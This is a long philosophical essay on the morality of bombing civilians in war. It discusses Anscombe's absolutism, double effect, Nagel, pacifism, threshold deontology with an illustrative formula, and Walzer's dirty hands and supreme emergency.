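In 1956 Oxford University decided to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Anscombe opposed it, lost, and published her reasons in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956). She returned to the subject in *War and Murder* (Anscombe, 1961). Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Choosing to kill innocent people, as an end or as a means to an end, is murder.
2. Murder is wrong whatever would follow from refusing to commit it.
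3. A government that destroys a city to make its enemy surrender is choosing to kill innocent people as a means.
4. So no government may do this, whatever would follow from refusing.

A supreme emergency affects only the consequences of refusing, so if the second premise is true, the emergency makes no difference. Walzer disputes that premise but accepts something close to the other two. He writes of "murders called necessary" and insists on describing them plainly.

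Anscombe rejected the common definition of "murder" as wrongful killing, according to Stuchlik (2024), whose *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* reconstructs her theory partly from her unpublished papers. That definition would make the premise trivially true, but nobody could then argue that an act is wrong because it is murder, since they would first have to settle whether it was wrong. Defenders of Hiroshima could simply deny that the bombing was murder.

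On Anscombe's account, a murderer is someone who causes a death, has to answer for it, and has no answer that clears him. Sleepwalking would clear him, and so would blameless ignorance, for example if he served his wife petrol from a bottle he had every reason to think held gin. But the good he expects from deliberately killing an innocent person does not clear him. A man who kills one innocent person to save five may believe he has a justification, but in her view it is a justification for murder. Her definition leaves open whether murder can ever be justified, and she thinks it can't.

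Anscombe uses "innocent" to mean, roughly, "not harming" rather than "blameless". People who are fighting, or who supply them with the means to fight, are not innocent. An enemy may attack a reluctant conscript, even one asleep in camp, because the conscript's role is to fight. If he surrenders, he becomes innocent and nobody may kill him. A farmer is innocent even if soldiers eat his wheat. In *War and Murder* Anscombe adds that people lose their innocence by taking part in something objectively unjust, which would seem to protect soldiers defending a just cause. If so, she departs from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides are equally legitimate targets.

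Anscombe knew the argument that everyone takes part in a modern war, since even buying a postage stamp or growing a potato helps the war effort. She replied sarcastically that children and the aged probably helped by cheering the soldiers up. The line between those who fight and those who don't may be hard to draw in places, but people can still tell day from night even though there is twilight. A very large number of the victims of Hiroshima were clearly not fighting.

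The ban does not depend on a treaty either. When the war began, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to attack civilians. Britain promised, but with a reservation that Anscombe took to mean it would do whatever the Germans did. She thought this treated the ban like the Queensberry Rules in boxing, which nobody expects a fighter to follow once his opponent has dropped them. But if killing a German child to frighten her government is murder, it is still murder after German airmen have bombed London. So Anscombe could not defend noncombatant immunity as Statman suggests, by treating the rules of war as a kind of agreement.

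Her critics called her high-minded and asked whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand was not enough. She mocked the question, but she agreed that, given the conditions, the atomic bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. She objected that those conditions included the Allies' own demand for unconditional surrender, which she called "the root of all evil". Walzer later said something similar about Hiroshima. But this objection does little to condemn the bombing of Germany in 1940, when the danger to Britain did not come from Britain's own demands. Her argument against that bombing depends entirely on the second premise.

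### Double effect and its abuse

Anscombe needs the principle of double effect partly to allow some wars, since even the most careful attacks on dockyards and munitions factories will kill some innocent people.

The distinction between intended and foreseen effects also protects people who refuse to do wrong. Suppose an innocent man will die unless I do something wicked. Anscombe points out that if I am as answerable for what I foresee as for what I do, I murder him by refusing. I could then only weigh one evil against another, and no prohibition could be absolute. She therefore thought the distinction was essential to Christian ethics.

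Readers sometimes make Anscombe stricter than she was. The writer Oliver Kamm attributed to her the view that killing the innocent is always murder, and offered as a counterexample the sinking of a Norwegian ferry that carried passengers along with heavy water, a material for the German atomic bomb project. Bertram (2007), in *Kamm versus Anscombe*, replied that she very plausibly allowed this sort of case. The saboteurs needed to sink the heavy water, and the passengers' deaths did not help them. Deng also makes the principle too narrow by saying that a permitted side effect must be unforeseeable, whereas Anscombe's attacker knows "as a matter of statistical certainty" that innocent people will die.

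Killing as a side effect can still be murder. Stuchlik explains that Anscombe saw deliberate killing of the innocent as the "hard core" of murder, surrounded by a blurrier area of unintended killings. That area includes killings by a man who burns down his house for the insurance, not caring whether anyone is inside. But suppose a man is racing out of town with a bomb about to explode. A policeman who doesn't know about the bomb jumps onto the car and blocks his view, and the driver swerves to shake him off, knowing that he may fall into the traffic. The policeman dies, but nobody would call the driver a murderer. Preventing a disaster can keep an unintended killing like this from being murder, but it can't do so for the deliberate killing of the innocent.

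Anscombe thought her fellow Catholics often abused the principle. She blamed a theory of intention, dating from the seventeenth century, that treats an intention as an inner act people can produce at will. If that were right, anyone could make an action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to do. Some writers of that century had argued that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master if he means only to keep his job. In Anscombe's own day, a schoolmaster assured a Catholic boy that the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been in the way of the bombs by accident.

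Anscombe replies that a person intends the means he chooses, whatever he tells himself. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* she applies this to targets that cannot be separated from the people around them. If an attacker can destroy his objective only by targeting the whole district, he can't very well say that its inhabitants died by accident.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel doubts that double effect can settle such cases. In *War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), written during the Vietnam War, he imagines a village of a hundred people, twenty of whom are guerrillas. A pilot who bombs the village seems to be killing everyone as a means of killing the twenty, but he can say that his means was bombing the area where the guerrillas were and that the civilians' deaths were a side effect. Nagel prefers a plainer distinction between what one does to people and what happens to them as a result. The pilot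 who bombs the village slaughters its civilians, however he describes his plan. By contrast, a doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients does not kill the other.

### Nagel's account of hostility

Nagel thinks most people feel the pull of both utilitarian reasons, which concern what will happen, and absolutist reasons, which concern what one is doing. An absolutist can try to bring about the best results, but only by permissible means.

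The prohibition can't cover every act that leads to an innocent person's death, because sometimes innocent people will die whatever one does, and then nothing would be permissible. It also can't rest on the idea that murder is the worst thing that can happen, because then one murder would be right whenever it prevented several others. Nagel concludes that absolutism requires people never to commit murder, but doesn't require them to prevent it by any means necessary. On this view, the murders that Germany would commit after a victory could not justify even one murder by Britain.

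Nagel bases this on the view that hostility is a relation between people and has to be justified by something about its target. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can argue with him about the fare, but flattening one of his tyres has nothing to do with the dispute. A candidate who blackmails his opponent over his wife's drinking is attacking him through something irrelevant to the election. If a man is throwing grenades at you, shooting him answers the threat he poses. You might also stop him by machine-gunning his wife and children nearby, because the shock would distract him, but Nagel calls this "Hiroshima on a smaller scale".

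The same idea rules out using some weapons against soldiers. Nagel objects to poison, dum-dum bullets and napalm because they do far more to a man than is needed to stop him fighting. He objects to weapons of mass annihilation because they are too indiscriminate to be directed at the threat an enemy poses.

He then suggests that treating someone horribly calls for a justification addressed to that person and not only to the world at large. Someone who leaves a person behind in a fire can tell him that she had to save the others, and a soldier with a bayonet can tell his enemy that it is one or the other of them. But Nagel thinks nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. He admits that a utilitarian would offer them exactly that explanation and expect reasonable victims to accept it. He also says his idea needs much more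 development.

Nagel's argument explains what is distinctively wrong with killing civilians better than it explains why no benefit could ever outweigh that wrong. Flattening the taxi driver's tyre is also misdirected hostility, yet nearly everyone would allow it if it were the only way to save a life. Nagel says that such restrictions matter more or less depending on how serious the case is, but he never quite supplies the further reason he needs for treating murder differently.

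He holds the absolutist position only with a qualification. He thinks people should keep to the prohibition unless the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". When they are, he says, it may become impossible to hold to absolutism, for example when a weak people faces annihilation or enslavement by a stronger one. Even then, he denies that the killing is justified: "It does not become all right." He suspects that the world can leave a person with no innocent course of action.

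Anscombe would not accept Nagel's dilemma, because she thinks there is always an innocent course, which is to refuse. Walzer takes the dilemma seriously but thinks political leaders can hardly help choosing the utilitarian side, because "that is what they are there for."

### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

People often suspect absolutists of self-indulgence. A president who refuses to bomb a city may seem to put his own moral purity above thousands of lives. His critics may say that a public servant should give the order and live with having done so.

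Nagel finds two confusions in this. First, murder can stain a person only if it is already wrong, so the wish to stay clean can't be what makes it wrong. Second, a justified sacrifice of integrity makes no sense, because someone who does what is justified keeps his integrity. Under any moral theory, people keep their hands clean in this sense by doing what is right under that theory, so a utilitarian who bombs the city has kept his hands clean by his own standards.

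This is a good answer to an accusation about motives. But the critic can drop the accusation and ask why it should matter so much who does the killing, when many more people will die if nobody does it.

Bierson (2024), in *Understanding Anscombe's Absolutism*, argues that Anscombe's absolutism had nothing to do with purity, although philosophers often read her that way. In her notebooks she considered a world full of peace, joy and affection in which someone has committed one murder. She thought it absurd to claim that this world must be worse than every world without a murder, however miserable. So she did not believe that the evil of committing murder always outweighs the evil of letting people die, and she denied that the prohibition on murder depended on weighing evils at all.

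Bierson explains her view with two uses of "can't". If I say that you can't move a box because a shelf will fall, you may reply that it's worth it. But suppose a child learning chess is told that his pawn can't move two squares because it has already moved. If he answers that he really needs to make the move this time, he has misunderstood what a rule is. Bierson thinks Anscombe saw the ban on murder as this kind of rule, one that determines which actions are open to us before we start comparing their results.

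On this reading, the ban can be absolute without murder having infinite weight. Bierson does not claim to show that the ban is correct, and the comparison with chess does not establish it. Players leave the board if the house catches fire, and a defender of supreme emergency could say he is proposing something similar. Anscombe would presumably answer that nobody can step outside morality, but she would still need to show that morality contains an absolute ban rather than one with an exception for extreme danger. Wee calls Anscombe "somewhat obscure" about why absolute prohibitions hold, and argues that she was more concerned with how people know them.

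Stuchlik finds two reasons in her unpublished papers. The first concerns the victim, who has done nothing to deserve death and whom nobody may kill for the sake of others. The second concerns the person asked to kill. If he refuses, others may suffer or die, but this does not defile them, because people can be defiled inwardly only by what they do themselves. A moral theory that sometimes requires murder therefore requires people to make themselves murderers. This second reason is closer to a concern with clean hands than Bierson's reading would suggest, although the concern is for everyone's hands and not only one's own.

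### Pacifism and the idea of murder

Anscombe thought pacifism was both false and unusually harmful. In her view, laws are ineffective without force, and some violent people can be stopped only by officers who are prepared to kill. She thought the same was true of enemies abroad, and that Hitler's persecution of the Jews would have given other countries "a reasonable cause of war".

She held pacifists partly responsible for the bombing of cities. Pacifists teach that all killing in war is wicked. People who respect this idea but can't live by it conclude that they have to accept evil and, once in a war, must "go the whole hog". She compared them to a swindler who says that absolute honesty would mean owning nothing, sighs over the ideal and goes on swindling. She thought this reasoning made people lose the distinction between killing and murder.

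Nagel also noticed that people who discuss war crimes often argue this way, so Anscombe was not making it up. But she gave no evidence that the argument had influenced the people who planned the raids. Harris and Portal said that bombing would win the war or that industrial cities were military targets, and neither claim comes from pacifism. A pacifist can also think that all killing in war is wrong but that killing children is much worse than killing soldiers. Anscombe admitted that her charge depends on pacifism being false. If pacifists are right, they can hardly be blamed when other people use their ideas as an excuse.

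McMahan (2010), in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, distinguishes absolute pacifists, who hold that war could never be justified, from other pacifists. He thinks absolute pacifists will find it difficult to allow killing in self-defence, since enough acts of self-defence by citizens of one country can add up to a war. Their view therefore seems to need an absolute ban on some type of act, such as intentionally killing a human being. Someone who accepts that ban can answer Walzer even more simply than Anscombe does, because the ban also rules out killing soldiers.

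Contingent pacifists argue from facts about actual wars. The version McMahan finds most plausible includes a very strong but not absolute constraint against knowingly killing innocent people, even when their deaths are unintended. Only preventing something vastly worse could override it. On this view, modern weapons kill so many bystanders that, in practice, no war meets this standard.

Such a pacifist is stricter than Anscombe about the people living near a munitions factory. But he is less strict about emergencies, because his constraint allows an exception. Unlike her, he can't dismiss a supreme emergency in principle, so he has to argue that a real one has never occurred, or that nobody could know that it had.

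Some contingent pacifists argue from proportionality. *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War* (2014) describes a version on which the harm done in fighting makes almost all wars with just causes unjust, and treats this position as more defensible than the claim that every war is unjust. In *Contingent Pacifism and the Moral Risks of Participating in War*, the philosopher Larry May stresses how hard it often is for soldiers to tell whether they are fighting in a just war. A soldier who is wrong about this may be killing people who have done nothing to lose their right to life.

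Other contingent pacifists claim that most soldiers on the unjust side are innocent as well. They use "innocent" to mean not responsible for a wrong, whereas Anscombe uses it to mean not doing harm. Many soldiers are conscripts, governments lie to them, and even experts disagree about which wars are just. If these things excuse the soldiers, nearly everyone who dies in a war is innocent, and any war is very hard to defend.

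McMahan sets out this case in order to reject it. He finds it hard to believe that the Germans who invaded Poland and the Soviet Union could not even have suspected that they were doing wrong. They were killing people who had been living peacefully at home, and hardly any of the soldiers refused. He is also sceptical about duress as an excuse. Many Americans who thought the Vietnam War was wrong fought in it, although they could have gone to Canada or Sweden, or to prison. He thinks that fear of looking cowardly moved many of them more than fear of punishment. He holds that any blame for fighting in a war without a just cause makes a soldier a legitimate target.

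The war against Hitler is also a difficult case for May's argument. British soldiers in 1940 had little reason to doubt that Germany was the aggressor. The proportionality argument is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on what soldiers know or deserve. But a pacifist who uses it has to count the people the Nazis would have killed after winning, as well as those who died in the fighting.

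Robert Holmes, a pacifist philosopher, would object to starting from just war theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that just war theorists typically ignore the central moral issue, the presumption that violence on such a massive scale is immoral. Nagel comes close to pacifism by a different argument. He considers whether modern war is too large and impersonal to be an acceptable form of hostility. If it is, absolutism would imply pacifism in practice. He does not develop the idea, but he doubts that a technology determines how it is used.

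### Nonviolence against the Nazis

Pacifists can recommend nonviolent resistance instead of surrender. Gene Sharp, a theorist of such resistance, proposed that a country could let an invader in and then make itself ungovernable through strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate. In the afterword to his book, Walzer takes this seriously, arguing that the invaders would have trouble running the railways or factories without local workers, and that their soldiers might lose heart among people who hated them but never fought. Walzer knew of no case in which such resistance had made an invader withdraw. But no people had ever trained for it as soldiers train for war, so he allows that it might work.

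He thinks nonviolent resistance could not have worked against the Nazis, because it depends on enemy soldiers refusing to kill unarmed people before those people give up. George Orwell doubted that Gandhi's methods could succeed in a country where the regime's opponents disappear in the night. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart thought nonviolent resistance only excited Hitler's urge to trample on weakness, although it embarrassed many of his generals.

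By Walzer's account, Gandhi advised the Jews of Germany to commit suicide rather than fight back, which is a terrible answer for people in their position. Walzer says nonviolence here turns into violence against oneself, and he can't understand why it should. A pacifist can reply that the war did not save most of Europe's Jews either. That is true, but Allied armies did stop the killing, and it is hard to see what else would have stopped it in time.

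Walzer gives pacifists more credit for what they can do after a defeat. He cites Czechoslovakia in 1968, where brief civilian resistance to the invasion expressed a people's will to survive and would probably be remembered for a long time. He also warns against asking too much of civilians. A general who orders his men to fight to the last at least addresses a limited number of soldiers, not a whole population.

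Walzer adds that nonviolent resisters need the rules of war. When they tell an enemy soldier that he must not shoot them because they are not shooting at him, they are claiming noncombatant immunity. Walzer therefore thinks that pacifists such as Tolstoy harm their own cause when they insist that violence is always unrestrained. Anscombe made much the same complaint about pacifists, although she had no interest in helping their campaigns.

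### When refusing lets more people die

Anscombe and the absolute pacifists must refuse to bomb a city even if bombing it would certainly prevent a massacre ten times as large and nothing else would. Nagel calls absolutism paradoxical because it can forbid choosing the lesser of two evils when those are the only choices. Anscombe's line about choosing to be destroyed sounds noble partly because it uses the word "we", but a British refusal in 1940 might also have doomed Poles, Jews and others who had made no such choice. Deng thinks Anscombe would have held to her position even if killing civilians had been the only alternative to a Nazi victory.

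Absolutists can reply that a massacre is the responsibility of the people who carry it out. As Stuchlik explains, Anscombe thought that a person causes harm by omission only if he could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. A cook who leaves out the salt spoils the potatoes, but the restaurant's guests, who could also have added it, do not, because salting them was not their duty. Nobody has a duty to save some people by wronging others. So if British ministers could have saved the Poles only by murdering Germans, they would not have killed the Poles by refusing.

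This shows that the ministers would not have been murderers, but not that they would have been right, because a defender of the exemption thinks they may, or even must, wrong the Germans in such a case. The answer also suits a private citizen better than a government. Anscombe bases the state's right to kill on its task of protecting people, so its ministers can't disclaim responsibility for failing to protect them. She would reply that this task authorises them to kill only people who are doing harm.

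Another answer, which builds on Bellamy's point about prediction, is that a leader who bombs a city knows he will kill many of its people but can only guess how many others he will save. Britain's raids in 1940, when crews could barely find a city, fell far short of Nagel's standard of extreme certainty. Anscombe would add that people often create the terrible choices they then complain about, as she thought the Allies did by demanding unconditional surrender.

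But a leader who refuses to bomb is also relying on a guess, and other people will suffer if he is wrong. More importantly, uncertainty is a reason to demand very good evidence, which someone might one day have, so it can't support an absolute ban.

Absolutists also worry about what an exception does to a rule. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes Anscombe as saying that the point of a strict prohibition is that "you are not to be tempted by fear or hope of consequences". A leader who will kill civilians only in extreme danger has to keep judging how extreme the danger is, and to do so when he is most afraid. Nagel observed that once officials seriously consider using weapons against whole populations, the usual speculations about freedom, peace and prosperity are enough to ease their consciences. The raids that continued after 1942 are a good example.

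This seems to be the best practical argument against the exemption. It gives governments a strong reason to treat the ban as absolute, as indirect consequentialists might. But it shows only that leaders are bad at recognising exceptions. Leaders who adopted the ban for this reason might still face a case in which the danger was as great as they feared and bombing would have averted it.

Anscombe's belief in God gave her a further reason to refuse even then. Some Catholics in her day thought it right to destroy Russian cities if that was the only way to save the Church in the West. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe told them to calculate what is for the best only within the limits of obedience to God, because the future is in his power. A believer can therefore refuse to murder and trust God with the outcome, while an absolutist without that faith has to refuse knowing that the massacre may happen.

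## Thresholds, excuses and guilt when the rule is broken

Many deontologists can't accept that a leader must let a massacre happen when he could prevent it by killing far fewer people, or that he may kill innocent people whenever doing so would save slightly more. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, took a position between these two in a 1989 article about torture and called himself a "threshold deontologist". In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander attacks this view. He describes it as holding that the forbidden act may even become a duty once enough lives are at risk, and that averting something horrible counts for more than making people better off.

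The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of threshold deontology. On the simple version, moral prohibitions no longer prevail once the consequences of obeying them pass a fixed level of awfulness. On the sliding-scale version, that level rises with the wrongness of the act, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The sliding scale is more plausible for killing in war, because a gain just large enough to justify killing one person should not also justify killing a million.

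### Putting numbers on the threshold

Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical functions to decide when someone may override a moral constraint. A very simple function for the bombing of cities can reuse *p* and *q* from Walzer's wager, the chances of the disaster without the bombing and with it. Let *N* be the number of people the disaster would kill and *K* the number of innocent people the bombing would kill. The bombing is permissible only if

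(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *r* × *K*

The left side is the expected number of lives saved, and *r* is how many expected lives each killing has to save. A simple consequentialist sets *r* at 1, and a threshold deontologist sets it well above 1. For an absolutist, no value is high enough. Passing the test doesn't make the bombing right, because there might still be a less harmful way to avert the disaster.

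Suppose that bombing German cities will kill 300,000 civilians and cut the chance of a Nazi victory from 50 to 45 per cent, and that a Nazi victory would kill 20 million people. These figures are invented, although 300,000 is close to Walzer's total for the whole British campaign. The bombing saves an expected 1 million lives (5 per cent of 20 million), or about 3.3 for each person killed. It passes the test if *r* is 2 and fails if *r* is 5.

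The result also depends on how much difference the bombing makes:

| Fall in the chance of a Nazi victory | Expected lives saved | Lives saved per person killed | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 400,000 | 1.3 | fails | fails |
| 5 percentage points | 1,000,000 | 3.3 | passes | fails |
| 10 percentage points | 2,000,000 | 6.7 | passes | passes |

Nobody in 1940 could have known which row was correct. Walzer declined to put numbers on the probabilities because he had no clear idea what they were or how anyone could calculate them. He also doubted that different figures would affect the moral argument unless they were very different. In the table, however, a change of three points reverses the verdict at *r* = 2.

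Walzer found such precise calculations repellent. Discussing the later raids, he made up a figure of 278,966 civilians and said that killing them to prevent an unknown but probably larger number of deaths would be "a fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act". But a leader who orders the raids and refuses to write the numbers down still relies on a rough guess about them.

It is also unclear how high *r* should be. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, argues that it has to be very high, because a theory that lets modest gains override a prohibition is hardly deontological. He takes seriously Nagel's suggestion that killing an innocent person is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent a very large evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people", and thinks a ratio of 4 to 1 might be too low. With *r* at 50, the bombing in the example would have to cut the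 chance of a Nazi victory by more than 75 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance starts at 50 per cent. With *r* above about 67, the bombing would not meet the threshold even if it turned certain defeat into certain victory.

So anyone who wants to justify the bombing with figures like these needs a low *r*. But if *r* is 5, a surgeon could pass the test by killing one healthy patient and using the organs to save six others, which almost everyone would condemn. A threshold deontologist could avoid this result by also requiring, as Walzer does, that the disaster be enormous. She could also count harms other than death. Walzer thought a Nazi victory would have enslaved and degraded people as well as killing them, and including those harms would raise the left side of the formula, but they are even harder to measure than the deaths.

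The formula is also too easy to satisfy when the imagined disaster is vast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximising expected utility may give implausible weight to small probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Multiplying the number of victims by *r* does little to prevent this. If a disaster would kill 2 billion people, lowering its chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 2 million lives, so an act that killed 300,000 people to achieve this would pass even at *r* = 5.

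A standard of proof might help. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers whether deontologists should require something like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone may kill, or should fit their theory into decision theory. He finds insurmountable problems with the first approach. But the second, at least in the simple form used here, lets a leader justify an atrocity by imagining a large enough disaster. Requiring the atrocity to reduce the probability of disaster by some minimum amount would at least stop that, although someone would have to choose the minimum.

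### Why this number and not another?

Alexander's main concern is how to choose the number. If a threshold deontologist says that the police may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives, Alexander asks why the number isn't 900 or 2,000. He suspects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in December 2024, still treats this as the main difficulty for the view.

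Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that thresholds are less foreign to deontology than Alexander thinks. Even in everyday cases, deontologists need to explain why a duty not to harm someone overrides the good that harming him would do. Moore answers that the more stringent obligation takes priority. By the same principle, the obligation to prevent a disaster takes priority when the stakes are high enough to make it the more stringent one. This makes the existence of a threshold less mysterious but does not establish where it is, and Moore accepts that somebody has to define stringency without assuming the answer.

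Cook thinks philosophers could find the threshold by presenting people with many invented cases and averaging their judgements, because moderate deontology, as he calls the view, is meant to organise common-sense moral beliefs. Alexander has said that even if nearly everyone's intuitions favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper reason to treat 56 as correct. Cook answers that a theory of common sense needs no deeper reason. He adds that people can revise their intuitions as they learn more and argue with each other.

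Cook's proposal works badly for war. He doubts that there is one correct set of judgements about thresholds and thinks the right answer for a person depends on the values of that person's group. The threshold for bombing German civilians would then depend on what the British valued, and people in Hamburg would have no say. Noncombatant immunity is supposed to protect people from such judgements by frightened and angry foreigners.

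Someone might reply that the threshold is simply vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects a similar reply in a debate about which beings matter morally, and argues instead that crossing a threshold changes moral status moderately, not radically. If that idea carries over to killing, it may not matter much that nobody can justify the exact number. But it doesn't carry over easily, because the usual threshold for killing marks a radical change, from murder to a permissible act.

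Martin Peterson's gradualism would remove the sharp change. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, discusses Peterson's proposal that rightness and wrongness come in degrees and depend on both consequences and deontological concerns. Bombing that saves 4.9 lives for each person killed could then be very slightly more wrong than bombing that saves 5.1. This seems closer to how people judge such cases. But a leader still has to either give the order or refuse, and a theory of degrees needs a further rule for choosing between them.

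Thresholds might also differ from person to person. Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, argues that friendship can lower them, making a normally impermissible act permissible, or even required, when someone does it for a friend. If the same were true of fellow citizens, it could explain Walzer's belief that a leader may do for his own people what he may not do for strangers. But the person he kills is not part of that relationship, and a German child doesn't lose any of her protection because a British minister cares more about British children.

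### Odd results near the threshold

Alexander also invents cases in which a fixed threshold has strange implications. In each, the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In the first case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb set to explode at noon. The police catch his innocent mother and torture her on live television until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so the police have to stop. They have tortured a woman to save one life, which the threshold was supposed to forbid. Alexander concludes that the other 99 hostages served only to bring the number up to the threshold.

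Cook replies that the police should continue. The torture was justified because it would save all 100 hostages, and this remains true until the last one is safe. If the terrorist stopped talking after fifty, Cook says, the torture would never have been permissible. Whether the police may torture him then depends on how many hostages it will save, which they can't know when they begin, so they would have to work with expected numbers.

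Judging the process as a whole would also be dangerous in war, where each new raid kills new people. Suppose the first raids kill 100,000 civilians and cut the chance of a Nazi victory from 50 per cent to 45 per cent. Later raids kill another 200,000 and cut it to 43.5 per cent. With 20 million lives at stake, as before, the later raids save 300,000 expected lives, only 1.5 for each person killed, so they fail at *r* = 2. But the whole campaign passes, because it saves 1.3 million expected lives and kills 300,000, a ratio of 4.3. A government that counted the campaign as one act could use the success of the early raids to excuse the later ones.

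A threshold deontologist should therefore apply the test to each new decision to kill. This brings back a milder form of Alexander's problem about the mother. After the first hostage is free, 99 lives remain at stake, but part of her suffering is already over, and saving fewer lives may be enough to justify the rest.

In the second case there are only 99 hostages, and the police can't act. They trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number at risk to 100, and then torture the mother and save everyone. The man may be better off, since the explosion might have injured him where he was. Cook answers that tricking him was wrong because the police used him as a means to justify torture. A government could similarly refuse to evacuate a threatened region so that defeat would be terrible enough to permit the bombing it wanted to carry out.

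The third case has 100 hostages again, but the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister, because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. The threshold allows one victim for 100 lives, so they have acted wrongly. Alexander asks whether they have wronged both siblings or only one, and if only one, which. The ratio test suggests that they have wronged both, because a plan to torture two people needs 200 lives to justify it, so the whole plan fails. The same seems right for bombing. If a leader kills twice as many people as the threshold allows, he can't tell half of the bereaved families that their relatives' deaths were permissible.

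Another objection is that the formula gives the same verdicts as a kind of consequentialism that counts each death the agent causes as *r* deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the sliding-scale version may always be equivalent to some theory of this sort. Saul Smilansky, whom Cook discusses, similarly objects that a "moderate deontologist" is really a pluralist, who weighs duties and consequences without giving either priority. Cook thinks a high enough threshold answers this objection.

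A better answer may be that the two theories differ about what follows when an act passes the test. A consequentialist who finds that bombing has the better result must require it. *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* (Lazar and Graham 2019) defends the view that deontology often merely permits such acts. A leader who could pass the test might therefore still refuse to bomb. Walzer is more demanding, since he says that a leader who meets his conditions must make the wager.

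Deontologists can also say that the victims keep their rights. Christa Johnson describes moderate deontologists as allowing people to "infringe" a constraint in extreme situations. Philosophers who use this word usually mean that the constraint still holds and that anyone who breaks it, even permissibly, has something to answer for. Consequentialists don't think a person who acts permissibly has anything to answer for, though they can say that feeling guilty is useful.

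### Dirty hands

Walzer thinks this remainder is guilt. In a 1973 article he described the problem of dirty hands, in which a politician does what the situation requires and is still guilty of a wrong. Primoratz recounts that Walzer asked there, "how can it be wrong to do what is right?" Walzer accepted the apparent paradox. He thought we would not want leaders who cared most about staying innocent, because they would fail in the duties of their office.

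The stakes in that article were much lower than a nation's survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* mentions Walzer's example of a leader who needs to torture a suspected terrorist, and notes that in Walzer's later work the need to override deep moral constraints arises only when catastrophe is near. The narrower doctrine is safer, but if a politician can have dirty hands for torturing one prisoner, it is less obvious why the idea should apply only in extreme danger when the victims are civilians in war.

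In "Emergency Ethics" Walzer explains that the rules of war remain in force in a supreme emergency, even when a leader overrides them. By acknowledging his guilt, the leader recognises how terrible his act was and helps to keep it from becoming an easy precedent. In *Just and Unjust Wars* Walzer calls the destruction of innocent people "a kind of blasphemy against our deepest moral commitments", even when there is no alternative.

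Whether someone can be right to do a thing and also guilty of it depends on what "guilty" means. It would be a contradiction to say that a leader ought, all things considered, both to bomb the city and not to bomb it. But breaking a duty to fulfil a weightier one can create further duties, such as apologising or paying compensation. If you break a stranger's window to phone for an ambulance, you have acted rightly, but you still owe him the cost of the repair.

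This is coherent, but Walzer wants more than a debt, because he writes of accepting "the burdens of criminality". If that means the leader deserves blame for his decision, the view is hard to follow, since nobody can sensibly advise a leader to bomb and then blame him for taking the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for people who call an act wrong but praise whoever does it, which is that someone deciding whether to act won't know whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise.

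Walzer's view is easiest to defend if the leader's guilt is about the victims rather than the decision. He has killed people who did nothing to lose their right to life, and he can never compensate them. A mother in Hamburg whose children died in a raid could accept that Britain had no other way to survive and still hold the minister who ordered the raid responsible for their deaths. If he felt nothing when he thought of her, something would be wrong with him. His guilt falls short of ordinary criminality, but it is more than regret at an unfortunate event.

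Two critics doubt that a supreme emergency dirties people's hands in a special way. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that people already understand the rules for justifying widespread violations of rights. War always dirties a person's hands, Coleman argues, but a supreme emergency need not make them dirtier. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks Walzer was wrong to reserve dirty hands for intentional killing. For Neu, anyone with moral reasons to act in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people already faces a supreme emergency.

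Neu is right that a family living beside a munitions factory had as much right to life as one in a residential district. A pilot who bombed the factory, foreseeing their deaths, may owe their relatives something too. But Walzer used "supreme emergency" to pick out the few cases where a leader might aim at the families themselves, and the term would be useless for that if it covered every such raid.

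### Duress as an excuse

The philosopher Brian Orend thinks Walzer's doctrine is "muddled in conception and dangerous in consequence". He objects that Walzer treats the rules about starting a war and the rules about fighting it as separate and equally important, but then lets the importance of winning override the rules about fighting. Primoratz replies that two sets of rules can be independent and normally carry equal weight even if one of them is not always absolute.

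Orend considers a supreme emergency a moral tragedy, by which, according to Bellamy, he means that "each viable option you face involves a severe moral violation". Whatever the leader does is wrong, so nothing can justify bombing a city, but a leader who does it to save his people may have an excuse.

Justifying an act means showing that it was right or at least permissible, while excusing it means accepting that it was wrong but denying that the person deserves blame, or full blame, for it. Orend illustrates the difference with a man who is about to be murdered and grabs an innocent bystander as a shield. We might at first call him a despicable coward, but on reflection decide that terror made him act more from animal instinct than from choice, and excuse him. Orend thinks instinct will take over in the same way when countries face destruction.

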